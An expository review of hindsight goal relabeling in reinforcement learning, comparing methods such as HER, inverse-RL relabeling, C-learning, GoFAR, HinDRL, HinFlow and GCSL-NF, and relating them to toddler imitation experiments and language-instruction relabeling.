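Across the five object tasks, GS-HER raised average success from 24.5% to 55.0%, close to the oracle's 60.6%. It made no difference for the point in the maze, whose state already matches the official goal. For the walking robot, GS-HER did slightly worse than whole-state goals, even though the oracle gained almost 25 points by ignoring the many details of the robot's legs that don't matter for navigation. With one learning method, the robot's success rate fell from 82% to 54%. Queries built from physically meaningful groups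 of variables raised the average to 68%, but someone has to define those groups. Vélez García and colleagues warn that queries may interfere with each other when training uses a mixture of them.

They also took a single network trained on the one-cube task and changed only the query. The network could move the cube to a given position, turn it to a given angle or bring the gripper to a given place. It still had difficulty getting the cube's position and orientation right at the same time.

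With a system like this, a user could ask for the mug to be on the shelf and the vase to be intact, without specifying the arm's posture. Training can also use goal states from other attempts, so the attempt that broke the vase could serve as an example of failure for goals that include an intact vase. But this works only if the state has a variable for the vase and the user remembers to include it in the goal.

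### Working out which task an attempt suits

Many tasks are not about reaching a state at all. A user may want a robot to move quickly, save energy or stay away from people, and no goal map can read such a task off the last frame. In *Rewriting History with Inverse RL*, Eysenbach and colleagues handle these cases by asking for which task the attempt would have been a good solution. They write ψ for a task and *r*_ψ for its reward, and assume that an agent pursuing ψ is exponentially more likely to produce an attempt the more reward it earns. By Bayes' rule, the best distribution of labels for an attempt τ is then

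*q*(ψ | τ) ∝ *p*(ψ) · exp(Σₜ *r*_ψ(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) − log *Z*(ψ))

Here *p*(ψ) is how common the task is. The normalizing term *Z*(ψ) sums the exponential of the total reward over all possible attempts, weighting each by how likely it is under the environment's dynamics. *Z*(ψ) is large for tasks that are easy or have large rewards, so subtracting its logarithm from an attempt's total reward measures how well the attempt did relative to the rewards available in that task.

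Suppose a robot has ten possible attempts. Nine take the mug out of the drying rack, and one of those nine puts it on the shelf. The task "empty the rack" gives a reward of 3 for any of the nine, "shelve the mug" gives 2 for the one that reaches the shelf, and all other rewards are 0. A relabeler that picks the task with the highest reward labels all nine "empty the rack", including the only attempt that shows how to shelve a mug. A normalized relabeler instead scores an attempt on each task by dividing e^reward by the sum of e^reward over all ten attempts. That sum is 9e³ + 1, or about 182, for emptying the rack and e² + 9, or about 16.4, for shelving. The shelving attempt scores e³/182 = 0.11 for emptying the rack and e²/16.4 = 0.45 for shelving. If both tasks are equally common and labels are sampled in proportion to these scores, it is labeled "shelve the mug" about 80% of the time. The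 other eight attempts that empty the rack are labeled "empty the rack" 64% of the time.

The term *p*(ψ) lets the designer's wishes influence the labels. If people wanted mugs shelved three times as often as they wanted racks emptied, those eight attempts would get the label "shelve the mug" 62% of the time, although all of them failed at it. An inferred label is therefore not always a goal the attempt achieved.

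Relabeling with the final state is the special case in which missing the goal costs infinitely much. The reward is

*r*_ψ = −∞ at the last step if the final state is not ψ, and 0 otherwise

For every goal the attempt missed, the exponential in the formula is exp(−∞) = 0. Only the actual final state has a positive probability, so it is always the label. Because there is one candidate, *p*(ψ) and *Z*(ψ) have no effect, so final-state relabeling does not account for how often people want a goal or how hard it is to reach. With a large but finite penalty, an attempt that just missed the shelf could keep the shelf as its goal.

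This kind of inference doesn't by itself teach a learner to avoid breaking the vase. If every candidate task deducts ten points for breaking it, the deduction cancels out when the formula compares the tasks, and the attempt still gets a label that matches where the mug ended up. The deduction is included in the recomputed reward, so a Q-learner can learn to avoid the collision, but a learner that clones the attempt will copy it. If some candidate tasks don't penalize broken vases, the formula will favor those.

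Eysenbach and colleagues also proved that relabeling never moves the data further from the ideal, in which the rewards for each task determine how likely its attempts are. The gain is at least as large as the average difference between the old labels and the inferred ones, and it shrinks to zero once the agent acts optimally. These results are about how well the labels match the attempts, and don't guarantee that training on the data will improve a policy. The example with actions x and y shows that cloning correctly labeled attempts can make a policy worse.

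### What inference adds in practice

The algorithm estimates *Z* from random batches of past data. When it has only single transitions rather than whole attempts, it uses Q-values in place of the total reward.

Relabeling with inverse reinforcement learning can reveal routes that no single attempt demonstrates. In a small grid, one recorded path went from A to B and another from C to D, and the two crossed. An agent could leave A and turn toward D at the crossing, so inverse reinforcement learning gave the steps from A both B and D as goals, while final-state relabeling gave them only B. Q-learning then reached every goal when it used the labels from inverse reinforcement learning, but only the goals in the top row when it used final-state labels.

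On six simulated goal-reaching tasks, the agent learned at least as fast with the inferred labels as with any of the alternatives. Final-state relabeling did well on some tasks but worse than random goals on others. Random goals were highly competitive when the researchers tuned the number of training updates. On versions of two tasks with much rarer rewards, the agent learned only with the inferred labels, even though the researchers gave the final-state and future-state methods an advantage by specifying which parts of the state the goal covered.

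To test whether the normalizing term matters, the team added a constant bonus to the reward for one of a simulated runner's target speeds. Without the term, relabeling assigned that speed to far too many demonstrations, and the cloned policy performed poorly. The bonus made no difference when the term was included. The method also improved learning on tasks that HER can't relabel, such as walking with different weights on speed, height and effort.

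Li, Pinto and Abbeel (2020), in *Generalized Hindsight for Reinforcement Learning*, arrived at a similar idea in the same year, but they compare each attempt with the agent's earlier ones. Their program draws *K* candidate tasks at random. For each candidate *v*, it computes the attempt's total reward *R*(τ | *v*) and the share of *N* recent attempts that earned no more than that on the same task:

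score(*v*) = (1/*N*) · Σⱼ 1[*R*(τ | *v*) ≥ *R*(τⱼ | *v*)]

The bracket equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. The candidate with the highest score becomes the label. Ranking removes differences in scale between tasks, as *Z* does in the other method. It also lets a mediocre attempt become the model solution for a task if all the others did worse on it.

The comparison takes time, so Li and colleagues offer a faster rule that picks the task with the largest value of *R*(τ | *v*) − *V*(*s*₀, *v*). Here *V* is the current policy's expected reward on that task from the starting state. To see how often each rule recovers the right task, they trained an agent fully, ran it on 1,000 tasks and used each rule to choose from 100 random candidates. The ranking method's choices were close to the true task, with some noise. The faster rule was slightly more precise, except on tasks with a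 heavy penalty for using energy. Choosing the task with the highest reward did poorly.

One of their test problems resembles the vase. A point has to reach a goal while keeping away from an obstacle and limiting its energy use, and each task sets the positions of both the goal and the obstacle. HER can move the goal to where the point ended up, but it has no rule for moving the obstacle, so it leaves the obstacle where it was. When the point took a curved path, the ranking method placed the obstacle inside the curve, since only an obstacle there would make the detour better than a straight line. This made the path a good demonstration of avoiding an obstacle. The agent may have curved only because it steered badly, so the inferred purpose fits the movement but may not be one the agent had.

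Across five simulated environments, both rules learned faster than the alternatives and reached higher final performance. The ranking method did so with as little as 20% of the experience. Li and colleagues found that one alternative, relabeling with random tasks, was clearly worse, although it had been competitive in *Rewriting History with Inverse RL*. The two papers used different tasks, and *Rewriting History* tuned the number of updates for the random method.

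### How many relabeled goals should be successes?

Relabeling also requires choosing the ratio of goals that the attempt reached to goals that it probably missed. Programmers usually set this ratio by trial and error. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine derived a value from theory in *C-Learning* (2020).

They begin with prediction. Their program trains a classifier on a state *s*, an action *a* and another state *x*, which either came later in the same attempt or is a random state from the data. If *p*₊(*x* | *s*, *a*) is the probability density of *x* among future states, with nearer ones counting more, and *p*(*x*) is its density in the data as a whole, the best classifier outputs

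*C* = *p*₊(*x* | *s*, *a*) / (*p*₊(*x* | *s*, *a*) + *p*(*x*))

as the probability that *x* came later. The ratio *C*/(1 − *C*) then equals *p*₊/*p*, which is how much more likely *x* becomes after the action. To reach *x*, the policy picks actions that make this ratio high.

The training rule closely resembles Q-learning with two kinds of relabeled goals: the very next state, which is a guaranteed success, and random states from the data. In C-learning the next state has weight 1 − γ, where γ is the discount. A random state has weight 1 + γ*w*, where *w* is the ratio *p*₊/*p* at the next step and averages 1 over random states. If a Q-learner is to use the same proportions, its share of random goals should be

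λ = (1 + γ) / ((1 − γ) + (1 + γ)) = (1 + γ)/2

With a discount of 0.98, λ is 0.99, so only one goal in a hundred should be the next state. This number doesn't apply directly to HER, which takes its successes from anywhere later in the attempt. But it is consistent with the finding that HER gets worse when too few records keep their original goals, because a learner needs many examples of actions that don't lead to a goal.

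In a small simulated world, Q-learning was very sensitive to λ, and the best value was almost exactly the predicted one. When λ was far from that value, the learner's predictions of future states were worse than assuming that all states were equally likely. In a maze, choosing the right λ cut the final distance to the goal by up to half. C-learning, which doesn't need λ to be tuned, matched the best relabeling methods on simpler control tasks and did substantially better on tasks where a simulated arm handled objects.

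Eysenbach and colleagues also criticize relabeling more broadly. When positions vary continuously and outcomes are slightly random, the chance of hitting a goal exactly is zero, so the true Q-value of every action is zero. Relabeling produces Q-values above zero, but these are neither expected rewards nor probability densities, and they conclude that it is unclear what such a learner optimizes. The criticism is weaker when any position within a few centimeters of the goal counts as success, as in HER's original experiments, because the chance of success is then well defined and above zero.

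The formula for λ doesn't depend on which goals people want. The random states come from places the agent has already been, so if a robot nearly always leaves mugs on tables, nearly all of its practice goals will be on tables, whatever the value of λ.

### Starting from the goals people want

Suppose a robot lifts a mug toward the shelf, then sets it down on the table. The lifting steps are good examples for the shelf, but HER with future goals uses them only for places the mug later passed through or ended up. Ma, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning via f-Advantage Regression*, argue on these grounds that HER's choice of goals is generally not the best one. If a policy learns by copying actions from recordings, they show that an action *a* in state *s* should count toward a goal *g* in proportion to

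*p*(*g* | *s*, *a*) · *d**(*s*, *a*; *g*) / *d*_data(*s*, *a*; *g*)

The first factor is how often *g* appears with that state and action in the data. In the fraction, *d** is how often the best policy for *g* would be in that state and take that action, and *d*_data is how often the recordings for *g* did. HER instead picks uniformly at random from the states that came later in the attempt. The two methods agree only for special rewards, such as the all-or-nothing reward behind final-state relabeling. This argument is about learners that copy actions, so it doesn't directly apply to Q-learning.

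Their method, goal-conditioned f-advantage regression (GoFAR), doesn't relabel. It keeps each attempt's commanded goal or, if the robot was only moving at random, draws a goal from those the designer cares about. It first learns a value *V*(*s*, *g*) for each state and goal from the recordings. It then clones the recorded actions, each with the weight

max(0, *R*(*s*, *g*) + γ · *V*(*s*′, *g*) − *V*(*s*, *g*) + 1)

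where *R* is the reward for the goal and *V*(*s*′, *g*) is the value after the action, averaged over what might happen next. A step that brings the mug closer to the shelf than expected gets a high weight for the shelf, and the step that lowers it onto the table gets a low weight. So a failed attempt can still teach the robot about the goal it missed.

These are the discounted rewards GoFAR earned on six simulated tasks, next to two methods that rely on HER. Most of the recordings came from random movement. Higher is better:

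| Task | GoFAR | Cloning with relabeling (GCSL) | DDPG with HER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a gripper to a point | 28.2 | 20.9 | 29.8 |
| Pick-and-place | 19.7 | 8.9 | 16.8 |
| Pushing | 18.2 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Sliding | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Positioning a robot hand's fingertips | 11.5 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Turning a valve | 9.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

GoFAR ranked best overall among five methods, and its lead over the runner-up was statistically significant on pushing, the fingertip task and the valve. A weighted version of GCSL did slightly better on sliding. The other methods performed much worse without relabeling, while adding it to GoFAR made no difference. Ma and colleagues also trained a real three-fingered robot to turn a valve, using 400,000 steps of random movement. GoFAR got within 10 degrees of the target on average, while most of the other methods made no progress.

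GoFAR was also the only method that kept its performance when the team added moderate noise to a robot's movements. With the strongest noise, it deteriorated about as much as the others.

GoFAR doesn't relabel, but it still needs useful recordings. Its guarantee depends on *M*, the largest ratio between how often the best policy takes an action in some situation and how often the recordings contain it. The possible loss grows in proportion to *M*, so the guarantee puts no limit on the loss if the recordings lack a necessary step. GoFAR also relies on a goal map to decide which states satisfy a goal, so if the map leaves out the vase, it won't learn to protect the vase.

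### When every moment achieves several goals

HER assumes that each goal is either met or unmet, and that a function can return the one goal a state achieves. Matthews and colleagues point out that everyday requests violate the second assumption. Many states satisfy "wash up the dishes", and each of those states also satisfies other requests. In their video game, relabeling with a random choice from the achieved goals will often produce a trivial goal, such as standing next to grass.

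In the simpler version of the game, they compared no relabeling, random goals, achieved goals, and mixtures of random and achieved goals. The best method stored two extra copies of each stretch of play, one with a goal it achieved and one with a goal chosen at random from the full list. The play usually misses the random goal, so those copies mostly teach the agent what its actions don't accomplish.

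Their all-goals network avoids this choice. Its updates don't depend on the commanded goal, so it can learn even when that goal is impossible. In the main experiments, the agent pursued only goals it had already achieved. When it could draw from the whole list of goals, every method did worse in the full game, but the all-goals network's lead over the others grew.

Learning about every goal doesn't ensure that an agent achieves the important ones. After a billion steps, with the all-goals network and the ordinary network working together, the agent could stand next to grass in every attempt, make a stone pickaxe in 87% and collect coal in 57%. It never made an iron pickaxe or reached the deepest dungeon level, which would essentially have won the game.

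Some goals that nobody needs for their own sake help with learning others. In tests with shorter random lists of goals, the success rate of an ordinary policy gradient method generally fell as the lists got longer, because it learned about only one goal from each step. But it became more successful at making a stone pickaxe with a longer list, probably because some of the added goals were stages in making one.

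The list of goals limits what a user can request. A household robot with separate entries for "mug on the shelf" and "vase intact" would learn Q-values for each, but the Q-values for the first would not depend on whether the vase breaks. To let a user request both together, the designer would have to add "mug on the shelf with the vase intact" as a separate goal.

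## What does relabeling discard from a person's failed demonstration?

When a person steers a robot arm toward a shelf but the mug ends on the table, the record shows what the person wanted and that these movements didn't achieve it. Relabeling with the final state throws both facts away. There are at least three ways to turn such a record into training data:

| The record as | Lesson for the learner | Assumption |
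|---|---|---|
| A demonstration of reaching the table | These movements put a mug on a table | The movements are a good way to get there |
| A flawed demonstration of reaching the shelf | Move like this, but finish on the shelf | Someone can work out the goal and the missing part |
| An example of what to avoid | Don't do this when the goal is the shelf | The movements caused the miss |

One record can support all three. The lifting movements may be worth copying when the goal is the shelf, and the final release may be worth avoiding. The whole attempt still shows one way to reach the table.

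### What toddlers copy from a failed attempt

From a very early age, people seem to treat a failed attempt as a flawed demonstration. In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) tested forty 18-month-olds with five toys built for the study so that none would be familiar. One was a dumbbell that came apart when pulled hard, and another was a box with a recessed button and a stick for pressing it. An adult handled each toy three times in about 20 seconds, and then the child had 20 seconds with it.

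Ten of the children saw the adult complete each act. Another ten saw only failed attempts, in which the adult's hand slipped off the end of the dumbbell, or the stick came down to the left of the button, then to the right, then too high. The adult gave no verbal or facial sign of having failed and never asked the child to copy anything. One control group saw the adult handle the toys without appearing to attempt the act, and another saw no demonstration.

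The children who saw only failures produced the intended act in 40 of 50 trials, and those who saw it completed did so in 38. The control groups produced it in 10 and 12. The children who had seen failures usually went straight to the intended act, after 5.1 seconds on average. A relabeler that looked only at outcomes would have relabeled the adult's three misses with the stick as three successful demonstrations of touching the box in the wrong place.

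In a second experiment, 60 other toddlers watched either a person or a mechanical device with pincers fail to pull the dumbbell apart. The pincers slid off the ends much as the person's fingers did. Of the children who had watched the person, 60% then pulled the toy apart, compared with 10% of those who had watched the device. Meltzoff concluded that children of this age understand people, but not objects, in terms of goals and intentions.

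A simpler explanation is that the children learned what the toys were for. To test this, Huang, Heyes and Charman, in *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"* (2002), repeated the experiment with copies of the toys and a new group, which saw each toy before and after the act while a screen hid the act itself. The researchers also recorded what each child did first. These are the percentages of trials in which children produced the intended act:

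| What the child saw | Meltzoff, within 20 seconds | Huang and colleagues, within 20 seconds | Huang and colleagues, first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The completed act | 76 | 76 | 60 |
| Failed attempts | 80 | 54 | 32 |
| Only the toy before and after | – | 48 | 26 |
| Unrelated handling | 20 | 25 | 12 |
| No demonstration | 24 | – | – |

Seeing the finished toy worked almost as well as seeing a person try and fail. On first actions, the children who saw failures did significantly worse than those who saw the completed act, and not significantly better than those who saw unrelated handling. In another experiment, children who only saw the relevant parts of the toys brought close together produced as many intended acts within 20 seconds as those who saw failures. Huang and colleagues argue that the children may have been learning about the objects rather than inferring what the adult intended.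 The experiment with the mechanical device is some evidence against this, since the toy and the movements were nearly the same in both conditions, but it used only one toy. The groups of ten were also too small to show which explanation is right.

On either explanation, the children did not try to copy the miss. Those who saw failures reproduced them as their first action in only 6% of trials. A relabeler could also draw on the person's apparent aim and on general knowledge of what people do with mugs and shelves, but a program that only records where the mug ended up has access to neither.

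An inferred aim can also be wrong. Meltzoff's adult was missing the button on purpose, so the children acted on an intention that the adult was only pretending to have. The adult missed in a different direction each time, which helped show where the target was. A robot with a single failed demonstration has less evidence of what the person was aiming for.

### Copying the attempt for the places it reached

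Relabeling works well on demonstrations that succeeded. In *Goal-conditioned Imitation Learning* (2019), Ding, Florensa and colleagues start with recordings of an expert reaching a range of goals. They relabel each step with later states from the same recording, reasoning that the expert would have made the same move if one of those states had been the goal. This is true only if the expert always takes the fastest route from each state in a recording to every later one.

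Relabeling discards nothing in this case, because the expert reached the original goal and the recording includes it. In the failed mug demonstration, however, the arm never reached the shelf, so the recording doesn't include that goal. The path to the table also isn't the fastest one, because the arm was heading for the shelf.

Part of the failed recording is still usable. Suppose the arm moves the mug efficiently toward the shelf until the thirtieth step, then turns and lowers it efficiently to the table. Of the 1,225 examples that goal-conditioned supervised learning (GCSL) would make from this attempt, 625 have both states before the turn or both after it, so the assumption holds. In the other 600, the starting state comes before the turn and the goal after it, and most of these would train the arm to take a detour. A program could leave those examples out, but it would need information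 about where the person's plan failed.

Ding and colleagues tested their relabeling on four simulated tasks, including pick-and-place and stacking two blocks, with 20 demonstrations for each. Relabeling improved behavioral cloning on all four. In a world of four connected rooms, a policy cloned without relabeling failed to reach many of the places the expert had passed through on the way to a goal.

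They also proposed a method called goalGAIL, which combines relabeling with *adversarial imitation*. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the expert's steps from the agent's, and the agent earns reward for steps that look like the expert's. For a step from *s* to *s*′, the reward is

(1 − δ) · 1[*s*′ = *g*] + δ · log *D*(*s*, *a*, *g*)

The bracket is 1 if the step reaches the goal and 0 otherwise. *D* is high when the discriminator classifies the step as an expert's. The weight δ started at 0.1. Hindsight experience replay (HER) alone eventually performed as well as the combined method but learned much more slowly. Adversarial imitation alone learned quickly at first, then stopped improving, because its reward didn't depend on whether the agent reached the goal.

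The discriminator can also score a step from the states before and after it, without using the action. A person can then demonstrate by moving the robot arm by hand, which leaves no record of motor commands. Without the expert's actions, GoalGAIL still did better on every task except pick-and-place than HER combined with behavioral cloning, which used those actions.

To simulate a clumsy expert, the researchers replaced between 10% and 50% of the expert's actions with random ones, depending on the task, and in most tasks added noise to the rest. With these demonstrations, cloning barely improved on plain HER, while the adversarial method still learned well. The researchers suggest that this is because a discriminator can reward any step in the right direction, whereas cloning has to match each action.

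This tolerance doesn't extend to the failed mug demonstration. The noisy expert was still trying to reach its goals, and its steps mostly led toward them. If a program relabeled the mug recording with the table as its goal and gave it to the discriminator as an expert demonstration, lifting the mug toward the shelf would count as expert behavior for reaching the table.

Roboticists also collect *play data*, in which a person operates a robot without an assigned task, opening drawers and moving objects around as they like. These recordings have no commanded goal for relabeling to discard. If someone picks up a mug out of curiosity and puts it on the table, "put the mug on the table" describes what they were doing about as well as any other label could. But people who are playing rarely take the fastest route, so copying them can still teach a robot to take detours. They may also try things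 that nobody would want a household robot to do on request.

*Relay policy learning* (Gupta and colleagues, 2019) also relabels human recordings. *Wish You Were Here* (Davchev, Sushkov and colleagues, 2022) describes the method as training a hierarchy of goal-conditioned policies to imitate relabeled demonstrations, then using those policies as a basis for reinforcement learning on several tasks. Both groups found that taking goals only from the agent's own attempts works poorly on long tasks.

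### Choosing goals from successful demonstrations

Davchev and colleagues studied tasks such as plugging in a 3.5-millimeter audio cable with two robot arms. Their method, HinDRL, takes relabeled goals from states in successful demonstrations, because HER's goals may stay close to where the agent starts on such tasks.

For the mug, those states might include the mug in the gripper, the mug level with the shelf and the mug standing on the shelf. For each step of an attempt, the program picks one of these states at random and checks whether the step reached it. An attempt that lifted the mug but failed to place it can count as a success for "mug level with the shelf", a stage on the way to what people want. An attempt that never came near the chosen state counts as a failure for that goal.

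No two recordings are identical, so the program needs a way to decide whether a state in the robot's attempt matches one in a demonstration. Davchev and colleagues either had an expert write down the features that matter, such as the distance to the socket, or trained a network to find them. The network learns to match moments across recordings in both directions, so if moment 12 in one recording is most similar to moment 20 in another, moment 20 should also be most similar to moment 12. As a result, the network gives similar codes to similar stages of the task, even when one person works faster than another. A state in the attempt counts as reaching the goal if its code is close enough to the goal's.

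Being close to the goal is not enough for the whole task, because a plug that is slightly out of place is not in the socket. The program therefore keeps a separate collection of final states from successful attempts and picks one as the commanded goal each time. The reward for the commanded task comes from testing whether the plug is actually in the socket, and the program adds the final state of each new success to the collection.

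Only successful trajectories contribute to the cloning part of training. Failed attempts affect the policy through Q-values, which can be low for detours. Across four tasks with one or two arms, HinDRL needed far fewer demonstrations than the methods it was compared with, about a tenth as many on most tasks. Its performance advantage grew with task difficulty.

HinDRL still needs some successful demonstrations. If every person who tried to put a mug on the shelf left it on the table, there would be no demonstrated states near the shelf to use as goals. HinDRL also draws goals uniformly from all demonstrated states, so if the demonstrators had an irrelevant habit, such as pausing above the table, the robot would practice that too.

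### Relabeling the movements but not the task

Another way to protect the person's aim is to keep it in a part of the system that relabeling never changes. *Translating Flow to Policy via Hindsight Online Imitation* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) divides a robot's controller into a planner and a policy. The planner learns from videos how a task should look. At each moment, it predicts the *flow*, the paths that selected points on the gripper and important objects should take across the camera image over the next few frames. The policy uses the current image and the flow to choose an action that should produce those movements.

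Their method, HinFlow, relabels only the policy's data:

1. The planner predicts a flow and the policy tries to follow it, with a little noise added to its actions.
2. After the attempt, tracking software finds how the points actually moved.
3. The program stores each action with the achieved flow in place of the predicted one.
4. The policy trains by behavioral cloning on the stored data.

Suppose the planner predicts that the mug will rise, but the gripper moves it sideways. The policy learns from the relabeled example how to move a mug sideways. The planner doesn't train on the attempt, so it will still predict an upward movement next time.

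The goals are also very near. The flow covered eight frames by default, which leaves little time for an action to be part of a detour. The paths of many points also leave less doubt about which action produced them than a label like "mug on the table" does. Both features probably reduce the problems that cloning has with distant goals. Performance dropped significantly when the flow covered only four frames, but 8, 12 and 16 all worked well.

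Zheng and colleagues tested HinFlow on seven simulated tasks, with one or five demonstrations for each and a larger collection of videos that didn't record the robot's actions. The robot received no reward or success signal. After 80,000 steps of practice, or about 300 to 400 attempts, it succeeded 84% of the time on average, 1.45 times the rate of the best alternative. On two difficult tasks, using a tool to pull a cube and hiding a chocolate, the average rose from near zero to 75%.

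On a real robot arm, the task was to pick up a computer mouse and put it on a pad. The planner trained on 100 videos, and the policy trained on two demonstrations. The robot succeeded in 8 of 20 trials before practice and in 19 of 20 after 86 practice attempts, which took about an hour. Behavioral cloning on the same two demonstrations succeeded in 4 of 20.

The planner can learn what to do from a different robot. In a simulated book-placing task, the planner trained on videos of one make of arm and five demonstrations on another. The second arm succeeded 48.1% of the time after practice, compared with 0.6% when the planner had only the five demonstrations. In a cube-poking task, adding the videos raised success from 24.4% to 61.3%.

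HinFlow needs at least one demonstration for the policy. Without any, success stayed close to zero because the robot moved too aimlessly for practice to help. Using more than one made little difference to the final results.

These were the robot's own failures, but the same division could also use a person's. The failed mug demonstration could help train the policy, since its short movements are good examples of how the arm moves a mug. The planner would train only on recordings that ended with the mug on the shelf, because the failed one would teach it to predict that a mug raised toward the shelf goes down to the table.

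Like the choice of goal map, the choice of points affects what relabeling discards. In the main camera's view, HinFlow tracks only the gripper and task-relevant objects, so the achieved flow might leave out a vase that the robot's elbow knocked over. Flows in a flat image can also be ambiguous about depth, a limitation Zheng and colleagues acknowledge.

### Counting the miss against the actions

HinDRL and HinFlow use successful examples to define the task. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* introduces GCSL with negative feedback (GCSL-NF), which uses the failure itself. Like GCSL, it trains on the achieved goals, but it also scores the same actions against the commanded goal.

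A network estimates *p*(*g* | *s*, *a*), the chance that taking action *a* in state *s* will lead to goal *g*, and the agent picks the action with the highest estimate. Training minimizes the sum of two losses:

*L*_achieved = *H*(*p*(*g*′ | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ), 1) + α · Σ *H*(*p*(*g*′ | *s*ₜ, *a*), 0)

*L*_commanded = γ^(*T*−*t*) · *H*(*p*(*g* | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ), sim(*s*_T, *g*))

*H* is the cross-entropy, a standard penalty that grows as an estimate moves away from its target. The first loss raises the estimate for the recorded action and a goal *g*′ that the attempt achieved. Its second term, with α at 0.2, lowers the estimates for all available actions *a*, so that actions without support in the data end up with low estimates. The other loss uses the commanded goal *g*, and its target is the similarity between *g* and the attempt's final state *s*_T, so the estimate falls if the attempt ended far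 from *g*.

To measure similarity, GCSL-NF trains another network to judge whether two states are likely to occur within five steps of each other. The positive examples are pairs of states that occur close together in one attempt, and the negative examples are pairs that occur further apart or come from different attempts. Two points on opposite sides of a wall would count as similar if measured by distance, even though it is hard to travel between them.

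In the mug example, the table and the shelf would probably be more than five steps apart. Training would then raise the robot's estimate of how likely these movements are to lead to the table and lower its estimate for the shelf.

These are the average final distances from the goal in five simulated tasks. HER here means a deep Q-network with relabeling.

| Task | GCSL-NF | GCSL | HER |
|---|---|---|---|
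| Moving a point in open space | 0.085 | 0.187 | 0.066 |
| Moving around an obstacle | 0.152 | 0.341 | 0.299 |
| Four rooms | 0.495 | 0.781 | 0.658 |
| Navigating by laser range readings | 0.344 | 0.435 | 0.734 |
| Pushing a puck | 0.078 | 0.306 | 0.463 |

GCSL-NF did better than GCSL on every task. The comparison with HER is less informative because HER used a reward based on distance instead of the usual sparse one, and distance is a misleading reward when walls are in the way.

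They also trained versions of the agent with only one of the two losses on the task with the obstacle. The agent got stuck when it trained only on achieved goals, since every failure counted as a success at something else. It improved slowly with only the commanded goals and did best with both. The achieved goals mattered most early in training, when nearly every attempt missed, and the commanded goals became more important later.

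Another test shows why a miss can be valuable. Before training, the researchers gave each agent a strong habit of moving right. GCSL never lost the habit, because relabeling turned each rightward trip into a good demonstration for a goal on the right. GCSL-NF lost it because the same trips also counted against moving right whenever the goal was elsewhere. HER failed the test even though it keeps the original goals, so keeping them doesn't guarantee that a learner will use them well.

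The same mechanism can teach an agent what to avoid on the way to a goal. The researchers marked a circular danger zone and, in both losses, set the target to zero for any action that would enter it. The agent could then no longer learn to cross the zone from attempts that had done so, even for goals those attempts had reached. After training, almost all versions of GCSL-NF reached their goals and stayed out of the center of the zone without outside enforcement. A designer could protect a vase this way, but would have to tell the program in advance that the vase matters.

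A similar rule worked for whole routes. The agent had to pass through a certain corner of the map before going to its goal, so a direct route was wrong even if it reached the goal. The program discarded relabeled segments that skipped the corner and set the targets for the full attempt to zero. GCSL-NF learned the rule more reliably than HER did with a penalty for breaking it.

### When a miss is poor evidence against the actions

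*Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* acknowledges that its signal doesn't identify why an attempt failed. The actions may have been wrong, something may have disturbed the robot, a motor may have malfunctioned, or the goal may have been impossible or badly specified.

Bad luck is the easiest of these to handle when there are many attempts. Suppose an action reaches its commanded goal 60% of the time, and the similarity is 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. The estimate that minimizes the commanded-goal loss is the average of the targets, 0.6, which is correct. With a single human demonstration there is nothing to average, so one unlucky slip gives a good action an estimate of 0.

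Even when the person did make a mistake, most of their actions may have been right. If the arm gripped the mug well, lifted it and then released it too soon, only the release deserves a low score. GCSL-NF gives less weight to earlier actions through the factor γ^(*T*−*t*), which helps in this case. But if a poor grip at the tenth step caused the mug to slip at the end, the grip should get more weight than the last movement. With a discount of 0.98, it gets less than half as much. Goal-conditioned f-advantage regression (GoFAR), which weights each step separately, could avoid this if it had learned good values from other recordings.

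The similarity measure can also rate a serious failure as a near success. It treats two states as close if they occur within a few steps of each other, in either order. Suppose some earlier mugs fell off the shelf and broke within five steps. The network could learn that a broken mug on the floor is close to a mug on the shelf, although no robot can get from the first state to the second.

A person may also have changed goals during the attempt. For example, they may have noticed that the shelf was full and put the mug on the table instead. The attempt then succeeded at its final goal, and relabeling it "mug on the table" matches what the person meant to do. But the recorded movements could be identical to those of someone who was too tired to reach the shelf, or whose controls had stopped responding. The person can explain what happened, so a note at the end of the demonstration, such as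 "slipped" or "shelf full", would help a designer decide how to use the recording.

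## How does relabeling work when the goal is a written instruction?

Cideron, Seurin and colleagues point out in *HIGhER* (2019) that when goals are sentences, there is no obvious way to map what an agent sees to an instruction it has satisfied. The relabeler therefore has to infer the instruction from a recording of the attempt, as in the robot experiments by Xu and colleagues.

One outcome can also satisfy several instructions. *ACTRCE* (Chan, Wu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an agent that walks up to a torch in a video game, which may have satisfied both "Reach a blue torch" and "Reach the largest blue object". Conversely, one instruction can fit outcomes that look nothing alike. *Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Gu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of "red ball in front of blue cube", which infinitely many arrangements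 satisfy. Sentences also have no natural distance between them that a learner could use to judge whether it came close.

Jiang and colleagues replaced the goal map with two tools. One lists true statements about a scene, and the other checks whether a given statement is true of it. In their simulated world of colored objects, programs could do both. They called the method "hindsight instruction relabeling", a name also used four years later for a different method for language models. In one version, the agent gets a reward only when a statement becomes true at that step. Without this rule, an arm that never moved would get a reward for "the mug is on the table" whenever the mug was already there.

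### Teachers and instruction writers in simulated worlds

In ACTRCE, a program called the teacher relabels attempts using the simulator's internal data. If an agent is told to go to the armor but reaches a blue torch, the teacher supplies the instruction "Go to blue torch", and ACTRCE stores the attempt with that instruction and a reward of 1. It also stores a copy with an instruction the agent did not satisfy and a reward of 0. Chan and colleagues found that training needed these negative examples.

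In a 3D room with seven objects, a Q-learner succeeded 8% of the time without the teacher and 80% with it. On instructions that joined two targets with "and", success rose from about 12% to 97%. To test whether the words themselves helped, the researchers replaced each instruction with an arbitrary code. Success on single targets did not change, but success on two-target instructions was only 24%. A network that reads words can reuse what it has learned about "green" or "torch". It also carried out 83% of the two-target instructions it had not seen in training. These figures are averages over only two training runs.

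Some of the teacher's labels described unwanted outcomes. In a grid world with pools of lava, when the agent walked into a pool, the teacher labeled the attempt with an instruction such as "Reach red lava", which also trained the agent to enter lava when told to. With six pools, agents that received these labels reached the wanted goals 80% of the time, compared with 63% for agents whose teacher described only wanted outcomes. Chan and colleagues suggest that practice at reaching lava teaches movements that are also useful for reaching other places.

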